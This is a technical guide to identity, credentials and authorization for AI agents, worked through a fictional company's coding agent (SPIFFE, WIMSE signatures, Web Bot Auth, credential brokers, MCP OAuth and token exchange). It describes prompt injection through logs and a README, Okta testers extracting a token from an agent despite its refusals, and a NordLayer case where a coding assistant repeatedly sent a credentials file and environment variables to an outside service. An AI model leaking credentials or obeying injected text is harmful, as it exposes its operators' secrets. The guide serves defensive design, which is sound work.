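An identity for each task would give the most detailed record, but SPIRE can issue one reliably only if each task has its own container, because workload attestation identifies processes and containers. If copy 2 handles requests from Moe and a colleague at the same time, both tasks run in the same process. SPIRE would then have to rely on the agent's own code to identify the task, and an attacker who controlled the agent could report the wrong one. Forty engineers who each ask fifteen questions a day would also create 600 identities a day, so Halden would have to write its permission rules for groups of identities.

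For Halden, the best arrangement is probably one identity per deployment, with the container and task numbers in each log entry. The repository's permission rules would then need only one stable name, and an investigator could still find the right container. AIMS lets a credential carry the container and task numbers as extra attributes, but a service can block a single copy only if it reads those attributes and checks them against a list. A company whose agents can move money or change production systems might reasonably give each copy its own identity and run each task in a fresh container.

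*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an IETF draft that builds on AIMS, requires an agent's identifier to be opaque and immutable, and forbids reassigning it to another agent. Opaque means that nobody should infer facts from the identifier's text. Halden's readable path isn't opaque, but the ban on reuse matters more in practice. If Halden retired `coding-agent` and gave the name to a different program in 2027, the new program would inherit any permissions that someone had forgotten to remove. An auditor might also attribute the old agent's actions to the new program.

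### Sub-agents and agents on laptops

Many agents divide their work by starting other agents. Suppose `coding-agent` starts a sub-agent to read test logs while it continues with Moe's question. According to the IETF's minutes, Karthik Rampalli told the WIMSE group's July 2026 meeting that sub-agents use the credentials of the agent that launched them, so every request appears to come from that agent. He proposed recording each step of the delegation separately. One participant asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession, and another suggested that existing OAuth techniques could prevent the sharing.

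Whether a sub-agent can have its own identity depends on where it runs. If it is another loop inside its parent's process, it can use the parent's private key, so proof of possession offers no protection, and SPIRE can't distinguish the two either. In a separate container, the sub-agent can have its own registration entry, `spiffe://halden.example/agents/log-reader`, and permission only to read test logs. If an instruction hidden in a log misled it, it could not submit a job with its own credentials, although it could still pass bad information back to `coding-agent`. For Halden, a separate container is worthwhile when a sub-agent reads untrusted text or needs different permissions. A sub-agent that only summarises a file for its parent can share the parent's identity.

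An agent on Moe's laptop raises a similar difficulty. If it runs under her user account, the operating system gives it the same user number as her editor and browser. SPIRE can also check the path or digest of the running program, but many agents are scripts, so SPIRE may find only the general-purpose interpreter that runs them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Fisher and Galluzzo, warns that such an agent can impersonate the user and has far more access than it needs. They suggest putting local agents in a tightly controlled container or similar sandbox. The sandbox would also give an identity system something distinct to recognise.

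### Who answers for the agent

The SPIFFE ID in the coding agent's certificate identifies a program, and Halden still needs a person or team to answer for it. Moe is responsible for what she asks the agent to do, and the access token already records her as `imoe`. But the platform team, rather than Moe, chose the agent's image, wrote its standing instructions and decided which machines it runs on. Halden should therefore record that team as the owner of `spiffe://halden.example/agents/coding-agent`, along with someone who can shut the agent down at night.

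This distinction matters when people leave. If Moe resigns, Halden should withdraw the authority she gave the agent, but the agent keeps working for other engineers. If Halden had set up an agent for her alone, it should also retire that agent's identity when she leaves. If the platform team's contact leaves, the agent can keep running, but Halden has to name a new contact to keep the record current.

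Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. They object strongly to people lending agents their own logins, because nobody can then tell who made a payment or shared a medical record. Consumer services find this harder to prevent than employers do, because a shop doesn't control its customers' agents, and an agent using a customer's password may look exactly like the customer. They mention early work at FIDO, the industry group for login standards, on authenticators that would tie an agent to its user.

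### Is an agent only a workload?

At an online meeting in June, recorded in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Pieter Kasselman defended AIMS's reliance on existing standards by arguing that AI is software. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by members of the drafting group, calls the problem "an assembly gap", meaning that the standards exist but few people have explained how to combine them.

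Others in the working group supported the project but doubted the definition. Yaron Sheffer thought the draft read like a shopping list of standards, and wanted it to explain whether WIMSE and OAuth could each work alone. Justin Richer, a chair of the group speaking for himself, said such a document must identify which cases it fits and which it does not. At the July meeting, one participant opposed the draft, saying it conflated definitions, and another asked whether something with only a client name and a secret was a workload.

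The workload view suits `coding-agent`. The agent is a program in a container, Halden controls the platform, and SPIRE can check all the information the repository server needs to apply its permission rules. The language model makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict, which is a reason to limit the agent's permissions but not to give it a different kind of certificate. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, a draft by Ni and Liu (2026) of Huawei, also starts from WIMSE, although it aims to give AI agents independent identities and ways to manage their credentials.

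The certificate is less useful to outside companies. If the agent contacts Halden's road-data supplier, and the supplier trusts Halden's signing authority, the certificate proves that the caller is `coding-agent` at Halden. It doesn't show whether anyone has tested the agent for safety, or whom to phone if the agent starts sending thousands of faulty requests.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues (2024) propose attaching IDs to instances of AI systems and making details about each instance available to the people who deal with it. An instance can be as small as one chat session. A user could check the system's safety certifications, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an incident. They compare this with aircraft, where an identifier picks out one plane and also leads to information about others of its type. They think the case for IDs is strongest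 for systems that can have large effects, such as by making financial transactions or contacting people.

The proposal complements a SPIFFE ID because it deals mainly with what outsiders can learn about a system and who is responsible for it. The supplier would still need to check cryptographically that the caller was entitled to the ID, and would need a reason to believe the attached information. If Halden wrote its own safety description, a signature would prove only that Halden had written it. Giving every chat session an ID could also let outsiders link a user's activities, so the supplier should have access to fewer details than an investigator does.

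Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) address cases where two parties have no authority in common. A DID, which the World Wide Web Consortium has standardised, leads to a document containing public keys. The DID's holder proves control of it by signing with a matching private key, and some types of DID need no central registry. In a comment to NIST, astral100 (2026) called the agency's focus on company standards well founded but asked it to include DIDs and the AT Protocol, an open protocol for social networks, as an identity system for agents in open networks.

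A DID lets a service recognise the same key holder on a later visit, but it doesn't establish who that holder is. With many types of DID, an agent blocked for abuse could also create a new DID within seconds. A service that cares about either problem needs a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement from someone it trusts, for example that Halden operates the agent. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID, which builds software for verifiable credentials, offered NIST its experience with identity systems that could be adapted for agents. Relying on these credentials makes the service depend on an issuer again, so DIDs add complexity without much benefit for a company's internal agents. They make more sense for agents that meet across the open internet with no prior agreement between their operators.

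### NIST's project

NIST's work began with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues, who proposed a demonstration project and asked for comments by 2 April 2026. Among other things, NIST asked whether an agent's identity should persist or belong to a particular task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

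NIST has published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub, and continues to accept feedback as it releases new material. The project's page is now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. The new title doesn't mean that the project now covers a more advanced kind of system.

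The August post, which also drew on the comments, recommends SPIFFE and OAuth as foundations for company agents and describes WIMSE as an emerging standard that builds on them. It also says that many organisations use short-lived agents without realising that the agents' credentials and permissions should be equally short-lived.

On 27 October NIST followed it with Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. That rules out running `coding-agent` under Moe's login. Halden could still comply by giving its three production copies one shared identity or one each, provided it could trace each action.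 NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a detailed practice guide.

### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google issue

Because Halden runs its own containers, it has to operate SPIRE or something like it. A company that hosts its agents with a large cloud provider can use the provider's identity service instead. The comparison below is based on three providers' documentation and describes their services as introduced in 2025.

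| | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity | Google's agent identity for Agent Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives an identity | An agent created from a "blueprint", a template for similar agents | An agent deployed on Amazon's AgentCore runtime, or one that a customer registers | An agent deployed on Agent Engine |
| How the agent authenticates | The blueprint's credential obtains tokens for the agent | Amazon issues a token that the agent uses to retrieve credentials for other services | Google issues a certificate with a SPIFFE ID, and access tokens tied to the certificate |
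| What an administrator can block | One agent, or all agents from a blueprint | One agent's identity; its permissions inside AWS come from a role that other agents may share | One deployed agent |

Google's design is the closest to AIMS, because the agent has a SPIFFE ID and a certificate that binds the ID to a key. Microsoft's design makes it easy to manage many similar agents, but anyone who steals the blueprint's credential may be able to obtain tokens for all of them. Microsoft therefore recommends managed identities, whose credentials its cloud handles, over stored secrets. Its service also records a sponsor, a person who is responsible for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs the agent. Amazon's service mainly provides a vault for the tokens and keys that agents use elsewhere, so its customers have to check both the agent's identity and the AWS role attached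 to it.

All three services generally identify each deployed agent rather than each task, but customers should check when an agent receives its own identity. In Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents, unpublished agents in the same project initially shared one identity, and each received a separate one when a developer published it. Permissions granted to the shared identity did not carry over, so an agent that had worked in testing could lose access to its data once published. The shared identity kept that access for every unpublished agent in the project until someone removed it.

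## Proving identity on each request and keeping credentials from the model

SPIRE has given `coding-agent` a certificate and a private key that work for an hour. The agent must use the key to prove its identity to the repository server and the scheduler. It can do this once, when it opens a connection, or with every request.

### Mutual TLS and proxies

With mutual TLS, the agent and the scheduler prove their identities to each other once, when they open a connection. Later requests travel inside that encrypted connection and do not need separate signatures. Kasselman and colleagues consider this well suited to short-lived workload identities, and give service meshes as an example. A service mesh is networking software that manages connections between the programs in a cluster.

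A client certificate proves the agent's identity on only one connection. Suppose Halden runs the scheduler on three servers behind a load balancer. The agent's connection ends at the load balancer, which checks the agent's certificate, decrypts the request and opens a second connection to one of the servers. That connection uses the load balancer's certificate, so every request appears to come from the same caller. The load balancer can copy the agent's name into a header, but the servers then have to trust the load balancer completely. They must also refuse direct connections, because anyone who connected directly could write the same header. API gateways and some serverless platforms cause the same problem.

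Mutual TLS does not automatically protect an access token either. Another Halden program with its own valid certificate could connect to the scheduler and present a stolen copy of the agent's token. To prevent this, the authorization server can put a fingerprint of the agent's certificate in the token, and the scheduler can check that it matches the certificate presented on the connection.

### Proofs inside the request

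DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is an IETF standard that adds to OAuth a proof that travels inside the request, so it can pass through a proxy. When the agent asks for an access token, it shows that it holds a private key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token. With each later call, the agent sends a signed token containing the HTTP method, the URL without its query string, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.

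DPoP does not cover the request body, so a compromised load balancer could change a job from four GPUs to forty and forward it with the proof intact. DPoP also doesn't require a workload identity. The proof shows that the caller holds the key named in the token, and the scheduler relies on the authorization server for the caller's name.

The WIMSE group's methods start from the workload identity instead. The IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines a certificate for proofs at the connection level and a workload identity token for proofs inside requests. The identity token contains the agent's identifier and public key, and Halden's own authority signs it. The agent must send a fresh proof with the token each time, so the token isn't a bearer credential.

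*WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) specifies one such proof, a signed token containing the target address, an expiry time seconds or minutes away, a unique identifier and a hash of the identity token. Because it is an ordinary signed token, developers can adapt it to message queues and other traffic that does not use HTTP. But its standard claims don't cover the request's method or body, so a proxy could change a read request into a delete request.

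The August 2026 revision moved the proof token into the request's `Authorization` header. That header can hold only one credential, so a request with a proof token can no longer carry a bearer token there. Campbell and Schwenkschuster intend this because a server that accepted either credential would be only as secure as the weaker one. Information about the user has to go in a separate header, with its hash included in the proof. Halden's scheduler reads Moe's access token from `Authorization`, so Halden would have to change the scheduler before using proof tokens there.

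HTTP Message Signatures, another IETF standard (RFC 9421), lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) specifies the minimum set of parts that workloads must sign. The method works only with HTTP and is harder to implement than a proof token, but it can protect the request body.

### One signed job request

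At 09:04 UTC, `coding-agent` submits Moe's evaluation. The long encoded values are cut short here:

```
POST /jobs?queue=evaluation HTTP/1.1
Host: scheduler.halden.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGci...
Workload-Identity-Token: eyJ0eXAi...
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Digest: sha-256=:Vn3k...:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@path" "@query"
  "authorization" "workload-identity-token"
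  "content-type" "content-digest");
  created=1791363840;expires=1791363900;
  nonce="k3Vt9QmZr81LxWc0";
  tag="wimse-workload-to-workload";
  wimse-aud="https://scheduler.halden.example/jobs"
Signature: sig1=:pR7d...:

{"repo":"planner","script":"eval/run.py","gpus":4}
```

The brackets after `sig1=` list the signed parts: the method, path, query string and four headers. One of those headers, `Content-Digest`, contains a hash of the body, so the signature protects the body too. The signature also covers the values after the list, including the expiry time, one minute after signing, and the nonce, a random value the agent uses only once. Proxies often rewrite the `Host` header, so it is unsigned, and the `wimse-aud` value names the intended recipient instead.

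The scheduler checks the request in this order:

1. It finds the signature by its tag, and rejects the request if two signatures have that tag.
2. It verifies the identity token and takes the agent's public key from it.
3. It hashes the body and compares the result with `Content-Digest`.
4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and verifies the signature.
5. It compares `wimse-aud` with a list in its own configuration, and checks the time.
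6. It looks up the nonce among those it has already seen, and records it if it is new.

If an attacker on the load balancer copies the request and sends it again at 09:04:20, the first five checks succeed because nothing has changed, but the scheduler finds the nonce in its records and rejects the request. A copy sent after 09:05 fails the time check, so the scheduler can delete each nonce soon after the signature expires. If the attacker changes the number of GPUs, the hash no longer matches, and replacing the hash makes the signature invalid.

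If each of Halden's three scheduler servers keeps its own list of nonces, the attacker can send the copy to a second server and start the job twice. Salowey and Sheffer recommend rejecting repeated nonces but do not require servers to share their lists. Halden can use one shared database, as long as the database checks and records each nonce in a single step. Otherwise, two copies that arrive together could both pass.

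The scheduler also has to check that the identity token and the access token refer to the same agent. Without that check, another Halden program that stole the access token could use it in a request signed with its own key. In a June 2026 review of the AIMS draft, Yaron Sheffer complained that it never explained how the two tokens relate, and asked whether they should have the same subject. At Halden they can't, because the access token's subject is Moe and the identity token's subject is the agent. The scheduler instead matches the agent's identifier with the access token's `client_id`.

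The agent can also demand a signed response that includes the nonce from its request, so a proxy cannot invent a result or return an old one. Signing is less practical for model calls because many services stream long answers, and Salowey and Sheffer acknowledge that a server may be unable to sign a streamed response.

| Method | What the caller signs | What remains exposed | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
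| Mutual TLS | Part of the exchange that opens the connection | The caller's identity beyond a proxy | Direct connections, such as the agent's to the repository server |
| DPoP | Method, address, time and a hash of the access token | The body, the query string and other headers | OAuth services that support it, especially outside the company |
| WIMSE proof token | Address, expiry time and hashes of the accompanying tokens | The method, the query string and the body | Message queues, and simple calls through trusted proxies |
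| HTTP Message Signatures, with the WIMSE rules | Method, path, query string, body hash, recipient and important headers | Any header left unsigned | Requests through proxies where an altered body could do damage, such as job submissions |

These methods can be combined, and signed requests should still travel over TLS. If a service supports none of them, the main protection is a short expiry time. This is true of the access token from Anthropic's federation service, which a thief could use for up to eight minutes in Halden's example. An attacker who copies the agent's private key can pass every check in the table until the credential expires. Security hardware can prevent this copying, but an attacker who controls the machine may still be able to make the hardware sign with the key.

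### Agents on public websites

To interpret the evaluation, `coding-agent` also reads the release notes for an open-source routing library on a public website. Halden has no account there, and the site has no record of Halden's signing authority. Websites usually identify automated visitors by a name in the `User-Agent` header, which anyone can copy, or by network address, which may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers.

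Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for such visitors to sign their requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, base it on the same signature standard, but the site finds the public key through a web address instead of an identity token. The agent's request includes these headers:

```
GET /releases/4.2 HTTP/1.1
Host: docs.routelib.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.halden.example"
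Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
  "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1791363720;expires=1791363780;
  keyid="mP4xT9...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Zc81...:
```

The site fetches a list of public keys from the fixed path `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory` at `agents.halden.example`. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches `keyid`, verifies the signature, and keeps the list for later visits. Halden can replace its key without losing its reputation because the site records the address it fetched the list from. The site must store each key with that address. If it looked up keys by fingerprint alone, a stranger could publish a key at another address, claim Halden's address in a request, and have the visit attributed to Halden.

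A stranger also chooses the address the site fetches, so the site should refuse addresses inside its own network and limit how large a list it downloads and how long it waits.

A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether it may read the page. Meunier and Major require only that the signature cover the site's name and the `Signature-Agent` value, and recommend that it expire within 24 hours. Anyone who captured such a minimal signature could use it on the same site for any page, method or body until it expired. Halden's agent also signs the method and path, and its signatures expire after a minute.

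The protocol has no way to revoke a key. Halden can remove a stolen key from its list, but a site may keep accepting the key until it refreshes its copy of the list. The draft's example list allows sites to keep a copy for a day.

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The working group published its first version on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's document history. A blog post, *web-bot-auth*, gives 30 April as the group's target for submitting standards for approval, so the work is behind schedule. According to the post, Cloudflare proposed two methods in May 2025, signatures and mutual TLS, and signatures have attracted far more interest. Developers have written implementations in several languages, including PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, which gives the proposal influential support but is weak evidence of how many sites check signatures.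 They note that most web requests are unsigned.

Signed identity could also give a few large intermediaries power over who may browse. Many websites use a proxy run by a company such as Cloudflare, and the draft allows the proxy to check signatures for them. If the company blocked unsigned agents by default, or admitted only agents on its own list, thousands of sites might do the same without their owners deciding to. A student with a home-made research tool would have to seek approval from the same few companies as a large AI developer. Some visitors also have good reasons to remain anonymous.

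The protocol itself needs no gatekeeper, because anyone with a web address can publish a key without registering, and any site can check signatures itself. Meunier and Major add that a site can infer nothing about a sender from a missing signature, and that their draft gives no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. The protocol therefore does not itself create a closed list, but one could still emerge, because the draft lets each site decide how to treat unsigned visitors, and in practice a large proxy company may decide for its customers. The risk depends mostly on these companies' default settings and on whether a small operator can appeal against a block.

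### Where the credential is attached

Whatever method the agent uses, software other than the language model should add the token or make the signature. Kasselman and colleagues stated explicitly that the model must never have access to credentials after Sheffer asked them to in his review. He argued that the model is the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection, and that a misled model could leak credentials or use them for unauthorised actions.

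In a reply on the WIMSE mailing list, Songbo Bu described how to separate the two. The part of the agent that exchanges text with the model is untrusted. Keys, tokens and signing belong in another component, which receives a limited request and can refuse it. Such a component is often called a credential broker. At Halden, a job submission would go through these steps:

1. The model outputs the name of an action and its details: `{"action":"submit_job","repo":"planner","script":"eval/run.py","gpus":4}`. The output contains no token and no server address.
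2. The agent's code passes this to the broker, which checks that `submit_job` is a permitted action and that the details have the right form.
3. The broker takes the scheduler's address from its own configuration, adds the access token and signs the request. If the model could choose the address, an attacker might have the broker send the token to a server of the attacker's choice.
4. The scheduler returns a job number. The broker removes any cookies, tokens or other credentials from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.
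5. The agent adds the job number to the model's next prompt.

If an agent can only call a few fixed tools, the broker can be ordinary code inside the agent. `coding-agent` can also run shell commands, which makes this unsafe. The model could output a command that prints the program's settings or reads a key file, and the result would enter the next prompt.

Halden runs the broker in its own container and changes the SPIRE registration entry to match the broker's image. SPIRE identifies the container, so if the broker shared one with the shell, a shell command could request the certificate and private key from the node agent. The shell's container gets neither the SPIRE socket nor the Kubernetes identity token that the broker uses to reach the model service, so it can use a credential only by requesting an action from the broker.

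### Evidence that agents disclose secrets

The usual alternative, relying on the model to refuse requests for secrets, failed in a test by Okta, an identity software company. The test used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps. IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* reports that the testers gave an agent broad access to a computer and assumed that an attacker had taken over its user's messaging account. Although the agent could refuse risky requests, the testers eventually obtained an access token from it. Okta's Jeremy Kirk concluded that companies should not rely on a model's guardrails to prevent leaks of sensitive information. The company recommends limiting what agents can reach, avoiding long-lived tokens and storing secrets centrally.

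The test involved one kind of agent with unusually wide access, and the report gives no success rate. Kirk also described the attack as slow. The test shows that disclosure is possible, so refusal should not be the only safeguard, but it does not show how often real attackers would succeed.

An agent can also disclose secrets without any attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case from NordLayer, a security vendor, in which an engineer asked a coding assistant to review some changes. The project's instructions pointed it to a file containing the access token it needed, along with production passwords and other credentials. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. Once, when it found no such file, it read all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. A broker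 would have let the assistant use the token it needed without seeing any of the credentials, provided that the engineer had also put the file and the variables out of its reach.

### Disclosure and misuse

A broker can keep its own credentials out of the prompt, but it can't recognise every secret in a reply. For example, if the agent reads the old commit in `planner` that contained the key `demo-2024`, the key reaches the model as part of a file. The broker can search for known key formats, but may miss an ordinary password or an encoded key.

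People can also bypass the broker. In NordLayer's second case, a company's MCP connection blocked an assistant from internal documentation, so an employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and it did. Halden would need to stop engineers from giving the agent their own tokens, and provide an approved way for it to get access when it has a legitimate need.

A broker does not stop the misuse of a permitted action. If the contractor's README misleads the model into requesting the job that copies `planner`, a broker that checks only the action's name and form will attach the real token and sign the request. To refuse the request, it would need a narrower rule, such as one that lets the agent run only `eval/run.py` from an approved commit.

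## Acting for a user without holding the user's credentials

The broker lets `coding-agent` prove its own identity without exposing a key to the model. To read `planner`, the agent also needs Moe's permission. OAuth lets her give it without sharing her password or a personal access token.

Halden offers `planner` to agents through an MCP server at `https://git.halden.example/planner/mcp`. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the protocol's 28 July 2026 revision, explains how an agent obtains a token for such a server. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can follow the protocol and still accept requests with no token. The rules apply only to servers reached over HTTP. A local server, which runs as a program on the agent's machine, should take its credentials from the environment. Halden's road-data lookups work that way, so the flow below does not protect the `roads-api`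 key.

### Finding the authorization server

The broker has no token yet, so it sends its first request without one. The MCP server refuses:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://git.halden.example/.well-known/
    oauth-protected-resource/planner/mcp",
  scope="repo:read"
```

The refusal includes the permission the agent needs and the address of a document about the server. If the address is missing, the broker tries two standard locations. The document names the authorization server that issues tokens for `planner`:

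```
{
  "resource": "https://git.halden.example/planner/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://auth.halden.example"]
}
```

The broker then fetches a second document, from `https://auth.halden.example/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server`. It lists where to send Moe for her approval, where to request tokens, and which protections the server supports. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, notes that the agent never has to guess where to get a token. But each MCP server chooses which authorization server to name, and a malicious MCP server can name one that is also malicious, so Halden still has to decide which MCP servers its agents may contact.

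The second document also contains the authorization server's address, labelled `issuer`, and the broker must confirm that this matches the address the broker started from. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a document at `attacker.example` whose `issuer` is `honest.example`. A client that accepted this document would record the wrong issuer, which a later check relies on.

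A malicious MCP server could also list `http://169.254.169.254/`, where programs on many cloud machines can get the machine's credentials. The broker can prevent this by refusing private addresses, as with Web Bot Auth, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends applying the same rule to redirects. If Halden's own authorization server is on a private network, the broker needs an exception for that host.

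### Identifying the agent

The authorization server must identify the program requesting access. If an administrator has registered the agent with the server, the agent should use that registration. An agent without a registration can instead use a client ID metadata document, a public description of the agent hosted at a web address that also serves as the agent's identifier. An older method, in which the agent registers itself automatically, is deprecated.

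Halden could register `coding-agent` by hand, since it runs both sides. It publishes a document anyway, so that the agent can use the same identifier with outside companies:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://agents.halden.example/coding-agent.json",
  "client_name": "Halden coding agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://agents.halden.example/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"],
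  "response_types": ["code"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "private_key_jwt",
  "jwks_uri": "https://agents.halden.example/client-keys.json"
}
```

Halden's logs shorten this identifier to `coding-agent`. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration*, the authorization server fetches the document and checks that the `client_id` inside it exactly matches the document's address. It also checks that the return address in the agent's request is in the `redirect_uris` list. Without the second check, an attacker could use the agent's identifier to ask for Moe's approval under the agent's name and have the result sent to another site.

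The check is weaker for an agent on a laptop. It often receives the result at `localhost`, an address that means "this machine", and any program on the laptop can listen there while claiming to be the real agent. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that a metadata document cannot prevent this by itself. It requires authorization servers to show the user the return host, and recommends an extra warning when `localhost` is the only return host.

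Halden's agent avoids the problem because its return address is on Halden's own server. It also signs its token requests with a private key, and the matching public key is at the `jwks_uri` address. All three production copies share the document, so the authorization server can't use it to identify which copy sent a request.

### Moe's approval and the code exchange

The rest of the flow uses PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which ensures that only the program that started a request can finish it.

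1. The broker generates a random secret, called the code verifier, and computes its SHA-256 hash. It also records that it expects an answer from `https://auth.halden.example`.
2. It sends Moe's browser to the authorization server with this request, shown here without web encoding:

```
https://auth.halden.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://agents.halden.example/coding-agent.json
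  &redirect_uri=https://agents.halden.example/callback
  &scope=repo:read
  &resource=https://git.halden.example/planner/mcp
  &code_challenge=Qm7xT2...
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=u81KpW...
```

3. Moe signs in with a passkey. The page shows her the agent's name, the permission and the return host, and she approves.
4. The authorization server sends her browser to the return address with a one-time code, the `state` value from the request, and its own address, labelled `iss`.
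5. The broker checks `state` and `iss`. It then sends the code, the code verifier and the `resource` value to the authorization server in a signed request.
6. The authorization server hashes the verifier, compares the result with the `code_challenge` from step 2, and returns an access token valid from 09:00 to 09:10.
7. The broker repeats its original request with the token. The MCP server checks the signature, expiry time, scope and audience, and returns `eval/run.py`.

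The code passes through Moe's browser, so an attacker might find it in a log or the browser's history. PKCE makes the stolen code useless, because the verifier has never left the broker. A client must refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't advertise PKCE support. The `state` check guards against a forged answer. Without it, an attacker might get Moe's browser to deliver a code from the attacker's account, and the agent could then save her work to that account.

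The `iss` check stops a mix-up attack. Suppose the agent also uses an outside MCP server whose authorization server belongs to an attacker. The broker starts a request there, but the attacker redirects Moe's browser to Halden's authorization server, which returns a genuine code. Without the check, the broker would try to redeem that code at the attacker's server. PKCE alone does not help, because the broker would send the verifier too. With the check, the broker compares `iss` with the issuer recorded in step 1 and detects the mismatch before it sends the code.

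Since July, clients must make this comparison whenever the response includes `iss`, and must reject a response without `iss` if the server has advertised that it sends one. But the Model Context Protocol only recommends that authorization servers send `iss`, so a client may still accept a response without it from a server that has never advertised it. A future revision will probably make `iss` compulsory.

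The `resource` value specifies the audience that the authorization server should put in the token. Without an audience restriction, a malicious MCP server that received a token from the agent could use it at other servers that accept tokens from the same issuer. Dissanayaka considers this the most common failure that attackers exploit in production. Clients must always send `resource`, but an authorization server might not support it, so MCP servers must check that a token is meant for them.

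The authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which lets the broker get new access tokens after 09:10 without asking Moe again. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that agents may keep working long after the user's last action, and that the July revision documents how to request refresh tokens for such work. To use a stolen refresh token at Halden, a thief would also need the agent's signing key, because the authorization server authenticates the agent at each refresh.

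### Why a tool must not pass the token on

The MCP server has to call another Halden service, `data.halden.example`, to return the test routes that `eval/run.py` uses. MCP forbids token passthrough, so the server must not forward the agent's token to that service, even though it already has the token and forwarding it would be the easiest way to make the call.

For the forwarded token to work, the data service would have to accept tokens issued for `planner`. Anyone who stole one from the MCP server could then call the data service directly and bypass any rate limits or checks that the MCP server applies. The data service would also log the MCP server's call as coming from `coding-agent`. If the chain had several services, each would hold a token that worked at all the others.

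The MCP server should instead obtain a new token through the standard that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify. It sends this request:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.halden.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=eyJhbGci...
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
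&resource=https://data.halden.example
&scope=data:read
```

The `subject_token` is the token the agent presented. The MCP server authenticates with its own certificate, and the authorization server decides whether the MCP server may act for Moe at the data service. If the authorization server skipped that step, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for tokens to other services. A request that names several services and scopes applies every scope to every service, so the MCP server should request one token at a time.

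The exchange doesn't cancel the old token or link it to the new one. If Halden revokes the agent's token at 09:03, a token the MCP server obtained at 09:02 keeps working until it expires, unless Halden has built a way to pass on the revocation. The new token should therefore be short-lived, and Halden makes it valid for one minute.

### Delegation and impersonation

Jones and colleagues distinguish two kinds of token that an exchange can produce. With impersonation, the new token names only Moe, and the data service cannot distinguish the MCP server from her. With delegation, the token names Moe and also the party acting for her. The decoded token below uses delegation:

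```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.halden.example",
  "sub": "imoe",
  "client_id": "planner-mcp",
  "aud": "https://data.halden.example",
  "scope": "data:read",
  "act": {
    "iss": "spiffe://halden.example",
    "sub": "spiffe://halden.example/services/planner-mcp",
    "sub_profile": "service",
    "act": {
      "iss": "spiffe://halden.example",
      "sub": "spiffe://halden.example/agents/coding-agent",
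      "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
    }
  },
  "iat": 1791363720,
  "exp": 1791363780
}
```

Moe is the subject. The outer `act` claim (short for actor) identifies the MCP server, which is making this call, and the inner one identifies the agent that called the MCP server. The format follows *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft that extends the `act` claim in the token exchange standard. The `iss` inside each `act` identifies the naming system that the actor's name belongs to, since two companies might both have an agent called `coding-agent`.

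Impersonation is simpler than delegation to add to an old service that recognizes only user names, and it can still limit what the caller may do and for how long. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues for explicit delegation because services often cannot tell an agent's actions from its user's. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding agent-specific credentials to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, so that a service could verify the user, the agent and the delegation between them.

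The drafts put the agent's name in different places. Kasselman and colleagues use `client_id`, as in the token that `coding-agent` sends to the scheduler. McGuinness objects that `client_id` identifies a registration, which several agents may share, and argues that the acting party needs a separate claim. Either approach works for Halden's first call because the registration covers only `coding-agent`. After the exchange, `client_id` names the MCP server, so the agent's name would be lost unless the authorization server had also recorded it under `act`.

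### Chains inside one service

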